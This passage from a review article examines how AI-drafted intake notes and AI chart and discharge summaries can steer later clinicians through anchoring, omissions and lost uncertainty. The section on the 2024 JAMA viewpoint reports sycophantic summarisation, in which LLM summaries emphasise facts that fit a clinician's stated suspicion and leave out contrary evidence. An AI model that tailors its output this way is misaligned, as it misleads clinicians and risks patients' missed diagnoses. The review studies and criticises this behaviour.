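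The difference in clots found during the emergency visit rests on very few patients. About 4,400 visits had the label, and doctors found a clot in roughly two of them, an unadjusted rate of 0.05%. At the rate for visits without the label, they would have found ten or eleven. Even among visits without the label, nearly four in five of the clots were found only after the patient had left the emergency department. Ly and colleagues accept that anchoring probably contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other causes, and they don't know whether the delays harmed anyone.

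Other explanations remain because the data lacked some of what a doctor or nurse could see. Coughing up blood or signs of a clot in one leg make a clot more likely, while swelling in both legs might point a doctor towards heart failure. A triage nurse might also have known that a patient came in every few months with the same problem. In any of these cases, the doctor may have been responding to the patient's condition rather than to the triage entry. Patients may also have told both the nurse and the doctor that their heart failure was getting worse. The doctor would then have heard the same framing directly from the patient, and deleting two words from the triage field would have changed little.

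Ly and colleagues suggest that giving doctors the patient's general signs and symptoms, instead of a specific diagnosis, may reduce anchoring. But this would also omit what an experienced nurse had noticed, unless the entry recorded the observation itself, such as the missed tablets.

Nurses wrote all of these entries, so the study is evidence about short human labels, not AI-drafted notes. An AI-drafted intake note might steer doctors more, because it can present the same diagnosis with a fluent and apparently complete history. It could also steer them less, because it has room to mention the flight and the calf pain. The patients were also not typical of emergency patients elsewhere, since nearly all were men and their average age was 72.

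### Wording that makes a patient less believable

The first account can also affect how much the next clinician trusts the patient. In a 2018 experiment, 413 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) at a US academic medical centre each read one of two notes about a fictional 28-year-old man. He had sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. Both notes contained the same medical information. In the neutral note, he still had 10/10 pain and was not tolerating his oxygen mask. In the other, he insisted that his pain was "still a 10" and refused the mask, and the note mentioned that he had been hanging out with friends outside a McDonald's.

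Readers of the stigmatising note had a worse attitude to the patient than readers of the neutral note, averaging 20.3 against 25.1 on a scale from 7 to 35. The residents, who also chose a treatment, managed his pain less aggressively after reading the stigmatising note (4.7 against 5.3 on a scale from 2 to 7). Yet 45% of those who read the stigmatising note thought its author felt neutral or positive about the patient. The researchers took the wording from real records but put about 20 differences into a single case, so an ordinary note would probably have a weaker effect.

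A later experiment on a different illness found a small effect in the same direction. Sheth, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees’ Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders*, gave 366 medical students a stigmatising or neutral description of a patient in opioid withdrawal. Students who read the stigmatising version chose less effective treatment, but the wording explained only about 1.3% of the variation in their choices. Students who had received more teaching about addiction made better choices.

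Biased wording may also make clinicians remember fewer facts. Wesevich, Langan and colleagues (2024), in *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes*, played recorded handovers to 169 residents and medical students. Biased versions led to less positive attitudes overall. Recall of a key clinical fact was 88% after biased handovers and 92% after neutral ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the wording blamed the patient or a parent, recall fell from 93% to 77%.

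Wording is also hard to separate from content in these handovers. In one, a woman with diabetes halved her dose because she thought her blood sugar was too low "but never actually checked". In the neutral version, she cut it after symptoms of low blood sugar. This is kinder, but it omits that she never measured her blood sugar, which a doctor adjusting her insulin would want to know. An AI scribe that politely rewrites a clinician's remarks could lose information in the same way, or could remove an insult but keep unjustified doubt about the patient.

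Evidence from real patients is weaker at showing that a note's wording causes errors. In a Clinician.com article, Stacey Kusterbeck describes a study by Katie Brooks and colleagues of 2,300 hospital admissions in which the patient died or went to intensive care. About 8% of patients with a diagnostic error had stigmatising language in their records, compared with about 4% of the others. One young man had numb, weak limbs, which his doctor wrote were "most likely due to malingering", or faking. He had Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse the breathing muscles, and he died of respiratory failure after a delayed diagnosis. The wording may have influenced later clinicians, or it may only have shown that his doctor had already stopped looking for a physical cause. Brooks considers both explanations plausible.

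### What trials of AI advice add

Trials of AI advice can show how readily doctors follow a wrong diagnosis from AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included training in how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

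Physicians who had the error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and those who had the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT. The flawed group's advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so accuracy on those cases probably fell by more than the average gap.

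The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice, not only from being misled by bad advice. For example, a physician who could reach a diagnosis only with correct advice would miss it when given flawed advice, which would add to the gap even if the flawed advice had no influence on them. A later trial of 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce over-reliance on AI.

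The result is only indirect evidence about notes. ChatGPT's recommendation was openly a machine's opinion, and the physicians could compare it with a written case that contained the facts. The next clinician reads a signed note as a colleague's account, and it may be the only source of those facts. In the invented case, the emergency doctor can't weigh the diagnosis against the flight because the note leaves out the flight, so a slanted note could mislead more than slanted advice. But she can also see the patient and ask new questions, which nobody in the trial could do.

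### Histories that an AI system takes before the visit

Some AI systems now interview the patient before the clinician does. Unlike an AI scribe, such a system also chooses the questions, so if it never asks about travel, even a perfect transcript won't include the patient's recent flight.

*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) tested a pre-LLM system of this kind. Twenty-two physicians in Japan each read 16 histories that the system had taken from real patients, with two minutes per case. Half of the physicians also saw the system's list of ten possible diagnoses. The researchers chose the cases so that the list contained the correct diagnosis in exactly half of them.

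The list made almost no difference to overall accuracy, which was 57.4% for physicians who saw it and 56.3% for those who didn't. When the list was wrong, physicians who saw it got 30.7% of cases right, compared with 38.6% for the others. The wrong suggestions may have misled them, but in a study this small the difference could also be chance. In 14.8% of their answers, physicians with the list offered only wrong diagnoses that were on it, and among the most junior doctors the figure was 25%.

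Physicians who never saw the list were right in 72.7% of the cases where the list was right, but in only 38.6% of those where it was wrong. The second set of cases may have been harder. The histories may also have lacked the facts that pointed to the right diagnosis, in which case the system and the physicians went wrong for the same reason, and hiding the system's diagnosis would not fix that. *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients*, which examined an automated history-taking system in clinical use, likewise found that only half of the system's top-ten lists included the correct diagnosis, and warned that a wrong diagnosis before the encounter can lead physicians to a wrong final one.

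Newer systems do better. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on the use of AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5, at a primary-care practice in Boston. One hundred patients chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent appointment. It chose its questions based on the diagnoses it was considering and the information it still lacked, then summarised its understanding so that the patient could correct it. The clinician received the transcript, a summary and the list of possible diagnoses.

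The final diagnosis was on the list for 88 of the 98 patients who completed both steps, and first on the list for 55. The interview can also correct earlier framing. Two other people had to leave the study because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason for the visit in their chart, which became clear only when they talked to AMIE.

Every clinician in the study was offered AMIE's output, so there was no comparison group to show whether it changed their decisions. Clinicians found it useful for preparation, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they had not had a chance to read it. If AMIE did influence clinicians, that could also have raised its apparent accuracy. For 52 patients, the final diagnosis was not confirmed by a test and rested on the judgement of a clinician who may have read AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these patients. Their illnesses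 may have been simpler, but the study can't rule out that some clinicians adopted AMIE's suggestion.

With other systems, the patient conveys the framing to the clinician. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026) tested an agent that helps patients prepare a summary and a ranked list of questions for their clinician. In a trial with 802 US adults, users felt better prepared than those who used a basic chatbot. Barr leaves effects on the visit itself to future research. Bringing such a summary to a visit would resemble the patient cueing that Ly and colleagues could not rule out, except that an AI system would have helped write the cue.

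### Why psychiatrists worry about anchoring

Psychiatrists depend heavily on what patients tell them and how patients behave, and they have fewer scans and blood tests than other doctors that might contradict a wrong account. In Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, eight psychiatrists in Dubai discussed an AI scribe after using it for the first time, with actors playing the patients. Four of the actors took part in a separate discussion.

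Participants in a study by Bokhari and colleagues worried that AI summaries might unduly influence clinical reasoning. One clinician said that "10 people with depression are 10 different people". Bokhari and colleagues were also concerned that summaries could anchor readers on the first documented impression, narrow the range of diagnoses, or import standard phrases that don't reflect the clinician's thinking. These fears are reasonable, but nobody in the study made a decision after reading another clinician's AI-drafted note.

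In one participant's example, the draft described a patient's mood as euphoric when it wasn't. Euphoria can be a sign of mania, so the word might lead the next psychiatrist to consider bipolar disorder. In another example, the clinician asked whether the patient could hear any voices, and the draft read "denied auditory hallucinations". The clinician liked the professional wording, but Bokhari and colleagues point out that it could imply a more explicit assessment than took place.

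The scribe's template had one feature that could help the next reader. It marked topics the psychiatrist had not covered, such as the patient's forensic history (any contact with the police or courts), as "not assessed". A reader who sees that entry knows to ask about the topic, but could easily mistake an omission for a normal finding.

### The trial that looked for changed decisions

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of AI-written intake. The trial randomised patients at two busy hospitals in western China to see a specialist with or without first talking to a chatbot called PreA, and analysed 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. PreA interviewed patients for about three and a half minutes and wrote a referral report with a history, preliminary diagnoses, and suggested tests and treatments. In the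 control group, specialists received only the patient's age and sex.

The designers tried to limit anchoring by having PreA give evidence for and against each of its one to three possible diagnoses. But specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on a report, which is probably enough to take in a diagnosis but not much of the evidence against it. Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average, compared with 4.41 in the control group. Patients who had used PreA rated their doctors as more attentive, so they evidently did not feel rushed.

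In a preplanned analysis, Tao and colleagues checked whether the reports changed doctors' decisions. Using 876 of the specialists' notes, they trained a program to distinguish those written after a PreA report from those written without one, and it performed no better than chance. They also found no significant difference in the content of histories and examinations, or in the number of diagnoses, tests and treatments. They call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt what the chatbot wrote.

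It is good evidence against wholesale copying, which the trial also discouraged by showing the report only on the patient's phone, but it is much weaker evidence against steering. If the reports changed ten patients' diagnoses from reflux to gastritis and ten others' from gastritis to reflux, twenty people would have a different diagnosis, but the two sets of notes would look alike and contain the same number of diagnoses.

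Other results from the trial are compatible with some influence. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of those named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. The report and the specialist's later note agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases. In more than a quarter of cases, the specialist's note had no diagnosis to compare, and in the rest the two agreed more than 90% of the time. This agreement could mean that PreA was usually right or that specialists sometimes followed it. Control patients never talked to PreA, so the researchers could not measure how often specialists would have reached the same diagnosis without reading its report.

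None of these studies has shown that the framing of an AI-written intake note changes what the next clinician decides, and the one that looked for changed decisions used a measure that could easily miss them. A clearer test would have every patient complete the AI interview, show the report to only half of the doctors, and compare how often each group's diagnoses matched it. To isolate framing, researchers could give two groups of doctors different but accurate notes about the same simulated patient, one of which named heart failure and left out the flight, and compare how many doctors in each group tested for a clot.

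## What discharge and chart summaries keep and leave out

A week in hospital can produce dozens of notes by doctors, nurses and visiting specialists, but the family doctor who takes over may read only the discharge summary. A chart summary similarly condenses a record that goes back years. Both save clinicians much-needed time, but the next clinician may never learn about something the summary omits, even if several people wrote it down.

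### From many notes to one account

An AI scribe works from one conversation, but a summary tool has to combine notes that several people wrote at different times and for different purposes. It must choose what to include, resolve contradictions, put the facts in order and name a main problem, and any of these steps can change how the case is framed.

Some selection happens before the model reads anything. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, tested a tool built into the Epic records system at the University of California, San Diego. It used only discharge summaries and the notes of emergency and outpatient physicians, so its summaries could not include a fact that only a ward nurse had recorded. Its model, an early version of GPT-4, could handle 8,192 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time.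 One physician complained that this limit had restricted a summary to two notes. Newer models can take in far more text, but a longer record also contains more repetition and conflicting entries.

Conflicting entries in a patient's record are hard to resolve automatically. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) describes projects in which LLMs extracted facts from patient records for clinical researchers. The models were generally good at interpreting notes and following instructions, but the teams had no solution for records with many conflicting answers to the same question. Trusting the latest entry often works, because diagnoses change as results come in, but text copied forward from earlier notes can put a year-old finding into yesterday's note.

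One summary in San Diego described a patient's narrowed heart valve as moderate, although the cardiology note had called it severe. The notes also discussed earlier heart scans, so the milder grade may have come from an old result, or it may simply have been a mistake. (In their discussion, Kahl and colleagues give the two grades the other way round.)

The order of the facts matters most in the opening line. MedAgentBrief, a tool that Stanford researchers built to summarise hospital stays, starts each summary with a one-sentence description of the patient. In an *Anonymized sample of a MedAgentBrief-generated summary*, that sentence gives a man's chronic viral infection, says he is "intermittently compliant with therapy", and lists a substance use disorder and an earlier bleed. All of this comes before the reasons for his admission, which were bleeding and withdrawal. These details may all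 be correct and relevant, but they introduce him to every later reader as someone who uses drugs or alcohol and doesn't always take his medicine, which could affect how far they trust his account of a new symptom.

If the earlier notes were also AI drafts, as in the experiments in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), the summary includes only part of what another model had already selected.

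### Two accurate summaries of one admission

Suppose the emergency doctor admits the invented patient to hospital to treat her heart failure. Her BNP is high, but it was about as high a year ago. On the second day she tells a nurse about her long flight and painful calf, and the nurse records both. That night a junior doctor writes "clot? scan if no better", which the day team doesn't take up. After four days of diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, she has lost three kilos and feels better, though she still gets breathless on the stairs. Here are two possible discharge summaries, each about 40 words long:

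> Summary A: Admitted with worsening heart failure. BNP raised. Lost 3 kg on intravenous diuretics and breathing improved. Home on a higher dose of water tablets. Family doctor to check kidney function in one week. Heart failure clinic in six weeks.

> Summary B: The patient was admitted with breathlessness, which was treated as heart failure. BNP was raised, as before. The patient lost 3 kg on diuretics but was still breathless on stairs, and reported a recent long flight and calf pain. The night doctor queried a clot. No scan was done. Follow-up is at the heart failure clinic in six weeks.

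Every statement in both summaries matches the notes. A week later the patient sees her family doctor, still short of breath. A doctor who has read Summary A might reasonably increase the water tablets again and wait for the clinic appointment. After reading Summary B, the same doctor would probably send her for a scan that day.

Summary B also has a drawback. It omits the new dose and the kidney test, and a higher dose of water tablets can harm the kidneys. If heart failure was the right diagnosis, Summary A would be more useful. In this example, a few more words would be enough to include everything, but a real admission generates far more facts, and a summary that kept them all would not save anyone time.

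### The argument that accuracy is not enough

In *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Require More Than Accuracy*, a January 2024 viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA, Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan point out that nobody has a correct answer to which data a summary should include or how to order them. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024) quotes their warning that differences in length, organisation and tone could all "nudge clinician interpretations and subsequent decisions". LLMs also produce text probabilistically, so the same request can produce different summaries.

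Goodman tested ChatGPT-4 on a small set of de-identified discharge documents. When she gave it the same prompt and the same documents, the summaries listed different conditions and emphasised different parts of the history, according to EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization*. Two doctors who request a summary of the same record in the same way could therefore start from different accounts of the patient.

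The most distinctive concern in the viewpoint is sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to fit their answers to what the user seems to expect. *Say hello to sycophantic summaries and AI hallucinations* (McDonald, 2024) quotes the concern that sycophantic summaries could emphasise facts that "comport with clinicians' preexisting suspicions" and so encourage confirmation bias. In another of Goodman's trials, ChatGPT-4 summarised a hypothetical patient's previous admissions, and the summaries differed in clinically meaningful ways depending on whether the prompt mentioned concern about a heart attack or about pneumonia.

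Some of this tailoring is useful. A doctor who suspects a heart attack wants to see the old heart tracings before the childhood asthma. Tailoring becomes dangerous when it leaves out evidence against the suspicion. If a doctor asks for a summary of the invented patient's heart failure and gets back the patient's weight, BNP and tablets, the doctor's own guess now looks like an independent finding from the record. The flight is still in the nurse's note, but the doctor now has less reason to look there.

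Goodman and colleagues also worried about small errors that complete a familiar set of symptoms. In their example, a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and the summary added "fever". That one word could lead a doctor to diagnose pneumonia when they might not have otherwise. The addition is easy to miss because a patient with chills and a cough often does have a fever.

They called for standards that include stress tests for sycophancy, and for clinical trials of summarising tools before widespread use. They also asked the US Food and Drug Administration to clarify when a summarising tool counts as a medical device. In their view, an LLM functions as a medical device when it is asked to summarise a patient's history "relevant to the risk of heart failure", even though the request is formally only for a summary.

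The viewpoint is based on a few demonstrations with an old model, and no clinician used the summaries to make a decision. Researchers have since measured omissions, errors, potential harm and the loss of uncertainty, but much less is known about how summaries affect care. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of AI, found the evidence on outcomes less developed for chart summaries than for AI scribes.

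Some products avoid part of the sycophancy problem by design. The San Diego tool, for example, used one fixed prompt for every user, so doctors could not add their own suspicions to the request. But the fixed prompt did not filter out earlier doctors' suspicions, which were already in the notes.

### Physicians and an LLM summarise the same hospital stays

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared two narratives of each of 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco, one that a physician had written at the time and one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from the notes of the stay. Twenty-two physicians rated the narratives without knowing whether a physician or the model had written them, and hospital doctors among them also checked both versions against the notes for errors.

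| Average result | LLM | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Concision (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |
| Errors per narrative | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Omissions per narrative | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies per narrative | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Unsupported additions per narrative | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Potential harm of an error (0 to 7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
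| Potential harm of the whole narrative (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The LLM left out twice as much as the physicians did, but the reviewers liked the two versions about equally. The small differences in overall quality and in unsupported additions could both be due to chance. The LLM's narratives were shorter and easier to follow, which apparently made up for the omissions. A hospital that only asks its doctors whether they like the summaries could therefore easily miss what was left out.

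Both harm scores for whole narratives are low, since a score of 1 means emotional distress or inconvenience. A typical LLM error was no more dangerous than a typical physician error, so the LLM's higher overall score probably reflects that it made more of them. Reviewers judged that 11 errors, six by the LLM and five by physicians, could cause permanent harm. Ten of the 11 were omissions.

The reviewers treated the notes as the truth. If the notes wrongly said that a patient had heart failure, a summary that repeated the diagnosis would count as accurate. This may have been unfair to the physicians, who could have known something about the patient that nobody had written down. If a physician put it in a summary, a reviewer would count it as an unsupported addition even if it corrected the record.

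The study covered only stays of three to six days, and newer models may do better. Physicians in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* edited a smaller share of LLM drafts than of physicians' drafts. But a search designed to find omissions can find more of them. In *OmitEHR* (2026), a program flagged facts that LLM summaries of hospital stays might be missing, and two clinicians reviewed its suggestions for 25 admissions. They confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, counting any that at least one of them accepted. This figure is hard to compare with San Francisco's 1.75 because the models and rules differed.

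### What Stanford's physicians found missing

Stanford used MedAgentBrief in a 24-bed hospital unit between August 1 and October 11, 2025. Every morning the unit's 11 physicians received an email with a draft summary for each of their patients, which they could use or ignore. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the system used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a first version from the admission notes and the latest note, revise it using the other notes in chronological order, then cross-check it and add citations.

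This design may favour the views of the first and most recent doctors, because the first draft takes its account of the problem from their notes. The later passes could correct that, but the published results don't show how often they did. Citations help a reader check the statements in a summary but are much less useful for finding omissions.

The system wrote 1,274 summaries covering 384 discharges, and physicians used its text in 219 of the final documents (57%). They gave feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and unsupported additions in two. They saw no potential for harm in 88 of the drafts, at most mild harm in 11 and likely moderate harm in one. (Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) gives 21 drafts with potential for mild harm, but the ratings would then add up to 110.)

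Physicians commented on 88 of the 219 drafts they used but on only 12 of the 165 they didn't. Doctors who found a draft badly wrong may have closed the email without commenting, so these figures may understate the errors.

The draft rated as likely to cause moderate harm correctly reported that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It omitted that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and that the oral antibiotics were a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. The next doctor would therefore think that the patient still had an infection under treatment, and might stop the tablets once it seemed to be over, removing the protection they were meant to give. Two independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk.

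The omissions that physicians described in their written comments were usually of three kinds. Some drafts left out plans for stable long-term conditions, some mentioned an important detail without enough emphasis, and some had what the researchers called "incomplete conveyance of diagnostic uncertainty or competing diagnoses". Neither account of the pilot includes the number of drafts in each group.

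The researchers concluded that physicians could identify these omissions during review and that the omissions did not change immediate decisions. This is reassuring for the hospital's own doctors, who had faced the uncertainty themselves and so could notice when a draft left it out.

But a discharge summary is for the family doctor, who needs to know what else to consider if the treatment doesn't work, so a competing diagnosis often matters most after the patient has gone home. In the invented case, the team has already decided to treat heart failure by the day of discharge, so leaving out the night doctor's question about a clot only starts to matter a week later, when the patient is still breathless. The pilot measured the hospital physicians' ratings, use of the drafts, time and burnout, none of which would reveal a family doctor's missed diagnosis.

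### How often a possible diagnosis becomes definite

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured the loss of uncertainty directly. They collected 1,200 clinical documents, including parts of discharge summaries and reports on scans and tissue samples. A program found 9,184 places where the text expressed how certain something was, as in "possible pneumonia" or "cannot exclude pulmonary embolism". Three LLMs then wrote a brief handover summary of each document.

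The summaries left out about half of the conditions and findings. Of those that remained, the models kept the original level of certainty for 43% to 46% and stated another 38% to 42% as plain fact, dropping the original wording about certainty. They expressed more doubt than the original for only about 2%.

Explicitly telling the models to preserve tentative statements reduced the share they stated as fact to between 24% and 29%. When Du and colleagues asked one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the certainty of single statements, it was right 78% of the time, so an inability to recognise doubt doesn't seem to be the main reason the models drop hedges. They suggest that models prioritise short, fluent text over keeping the hedges.

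These percentages call for some caution. More than a third of the phrases were plain denials such as "no evidence of", so the results don't apply only to doubtful diagnoses. The matching was automatic, and human checkers judged that 82% of the phrases the program extracted were correct. The three LLMs were also smaller than the strongest models now available.

Each model also worked from a single document, whereas a discharge summary covers a stay in which doctors settle many questions. If a scan on the third day confirms a "possible pneumonia" from the first, the summary should say "pneumonia". The tool has to tell apart the doubts that were resolved during the stay and those still open when the patient left, and Du and colleagues didn't test that. They plan to study whether distorted certainty changes clinicians' decisions.

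Doctors describe a similar loss. Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 US physicians and interviewed four for *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*. Several said that AI systems reproduce a doctor's conclusions better than the reasoning that led to them. A cardiology trainee worried that overly coherent summaries could hide unresolved questions. These are impressions from a small group, and 15 of the 39 had never used AI-generated notes.

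### Readers who have never met the patient

A doctor who reads a summary of her own patient can compare it with what she remembers. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, explain why a longitudinal summary, which condenses years of records from many visits, is harder to check. It is often a clinician's first introduction to the patient, so the reader has to learn about the patient and judge whether each statement is true at the same time. An unusual detail could be a rare but real part of the history or an error by the model, and someone new to the case may not be able to tell which.

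An omission is harder to catch than a suspicious statement because nothing on the page prompts the reader to look it up. Someone who knows the invented patient might read Summary A and ask what happened about the clot. A family doctor who has never heard of the flight sees what looks like a complete and sensible account, and has no particular reason to search four days of nursing notes.

This argument is strong but mostly untested. Parambath and colleagues had 46 clinicians try their software on invented records and asked how usable they found it. The researchers did not measure whether the clinicians could detect errors or omissions. All three authors hold shares in the company that makes the software.

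In the San Diego test, ten physicians who were looking for faults commented on 147 chart summaries. They complained of missing information 46 times and of false information five times. One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes the tool had summarised. The physician who noticed had evidently seen the note. In ordinary use, people use chart summaries to avoid reading the notes, so they would probably catch fewer omissions than these testers did.

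In a hospital, the doctor who signs the discharge summary may also be new to the patient. April Liang, a Stanford physician and co-author of the MedAgentBrief study, found the tool especially helpful for complex patients with long stays whom she had met shortly before they went home. One draft highlighted anaemia that had little to do with the patient's admission but that the family doctor needed to know about. Liang said that the drafts included things she "wasn't fully aware of". Without the draft, the family doctor might never have learned of the anaemia. But a doctor who depends on the draft to learn about the patient is also poorly placed to notice what it leaves out, so having a treating clinician review the summary may help little in these cases.

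Readers don't always trust summaries, which limits how much a slanted one can influence them. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians answered questions about patients' charts with and without AI summaries. The summaries saved no significant time, and some physicians disregarded them entirely after noticing what seemed to be minor inaccuracies. But that kind of distrust depends on visible mistakes, and readers won't find any in a summary that is accurate but incomplete.

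### When AI summaries left out less

AI summaries don't always omit more than those written by people. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) had seven primary-care doctors in England write 70 fictional patient records, each with ten consultations spread over at least two years. GPT-4 and a doctor who had not written the record each summarised it in about 100 words for a clinician about to see the patient. Three other doctors then rated both summaries with access to the full record.

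The raters judged the AI summaries better at avoiding important omissions and were more willing to accept them for clinical use without edits. They still slightly preferred the doctors' summaries overall, scoring them 7.39 out of 10 and the AI summaries 7.00. Their main complaint about the AI summaries was clutter. Raters agreed that the doctors' summaries contained nothing superfluous in 91.9% of cases, compared with only 40.5% for the AI summaries.

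This seems to contradict the San Francisco results, but in both studies the texts that omitted less were also less economical. The physicians' narratives in San Francisco were less concise, and the AI summaries in Shemtob's study had more superfluous material. Much of the difference may therefore come from how much each text was meant to include, which a hospital can partly control through its instructions to the model.

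The San Francisco physicians had written their narratives as part of the patients' care, while the doctors in Shemtob's study, like GPT-4, knew nothing about the fictional patients beyond the record. The second comparison is more realistic for a chart summary. The doctors in Shemtob's study took a median of seven minutes to read a record before they started writing. Almost nobody has that long in a standard ten-minute British appointment, so the practical alternative to an AI summary may be a quick look at the last two entries. An AI summary that omits some facts could easily be better than that.

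The study has weaknesses that probably matter more for framing than for simple omissions. Each fictional record came from a single doctor, so it was unlikely to contain the disagreements between authors that build up in a real one. About 90% of the time, raters correctly guessed whether a person or an AI had written a summary, and all the participating doctors were co-authors of the study.

*DistillNote* (2025) offers different evidence that summaries can keep what matters. It tested how well a model could predict heart failure from AI summaries instead of full notes. The summaries were 36% to 79% shorter, but predictions from them were only 1.2% to 4.0% worse. That is impressive compression, but the test covered only one question, which the researchers had chosen in advance. A summary of the invented patient would be sure to mention heart failure, so it could easily pass the same test and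 still leave out the flight.

Shemtob's raters found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the doctors', and labelled only one of the AI's as a hallucination. That summary reported a decision to increase a patient's diabetes medication "due to worsening control". The doctor had increased the dose only because the patient had tolerated the starting dose well, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether the diabetes was getting worse.

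## What happens when AI systems read AI-written notes

The next reader of an AI-drafted note may be another AI system. One model drafts a visit note, a clinician signs it, and weeks later a second model reads it to write a summary or suggest a diagnosis. If a clinician approves that output too, it becomes part of the record that other models can read.

Hospitals can already get AI tools that write notes and AI tools that summarise them from the same company. Epic sells an AI note-taker. In August 2026 it also launched Ergo Visit, which summarises information from across a patient's record for outpatient clinicians (Hughes, 2026, *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*). OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes a read-only link that lets clinicians review a patient's notes, medicines and test results in ChatGPT. A clinician could still copy ChatGPT's summary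 into a note.

Suppose the emergency doctor in the invented case had relied on an AI chart summary instead of opening the earlier visit note. The summary lists "known heart failure, recent exacerbation". This matches the earlier note, but that note leaves out the flight and the calf pain. Her AI scribe uses the record as context and drafts a note with the same diagnosis. A model that later reads the earlier note, the summary and the new note could easily count one doctor's impression three times.

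### AI summaries added to real records

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, a November 2026 study by Jinghui Liu, Anthony Nguyen and Taylan Gurgenci, directly tests how one model's text affects another's. The study added AI-written text to the records of 300 hospital admissions from before LLMs were in use. A second model, the reader model, then wrote the "hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes the stay. The researchers compared the result with what the same model wrote from a matched record.

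In the first experiment, the researchers inserted AI summaries of about 200 words each between the existing notes. They varied the dose, which is the share of the final record made up of inserted text, from 5% to 50%. To reach a dose of d in a record of W words, they needed to add dW/(1 − d) words. For a 6,000-word record, a 25% dose therefore means adding 2,000 words, or about ten summaries, and a 50% dose means adding 6,000.

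Any extra text might make a record harder to use, whoever wrote it, so the researchers made other versions with the same amount of text added in the same places. Some contained passages copied from the patient's earlier notes, and others contained boilerplate with no facts about the patient.

The copied text and the boilerplate made little difference to the reader model's output. The AI summaries made it slightly worse, and the effect grew as they took up more of the record. When they made up half the record, an LLM judge rated the model's hospital course 0.47 points less accurate, on a scale from 1 to 5, than when copied snippets did. All seven reader models wrote text less like the clinician's own hospital course when the record contained AI summaries instead of copied notes. The effect was only about half as large as the ordinary variation between runs of the same model. The decline was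 about the same for one model that read summaries it had written itself.

Liu and colleagues also had a model reword the copied notes without changing their content. This had almost no effect, so the decline seems to come from the content of the AI summaries rather than their style. At a 25% dose of AI summaries, the hospital course contained about four more claims than with copied notes, and a smaller share of its claims matched the clinician's version. Contradictions barely increased. Many of the extra claims may have been true details that the clinician thought too minor to include, so the problem looks more like misplaced emphasis than factual error.

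Repetition alone does not seem to explain the damage from the AI summaries. Each summary restated the patient's main problems and the working assessment, but one set of copied passages also repeated earlier assessments and plans, and it did much less damage. The study did not test whether the summaries made the reader model more committed to the team's working diagnosis, which is the most important question for framing.

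### Unconfirmed diagnoses added to existing notes

The second experiment comes closer to that question. It concerns "diagnostic overcall," the researchers' term for when an AI tool documents a possible diagnosis that the record doesn't support and that a clinician would have left out. In their example, a clinician writes that a cancer is unlikely to have returned, and mentions it only because the patient keeps asking. A model might take this to mean that the team is actively considering a recurrence.

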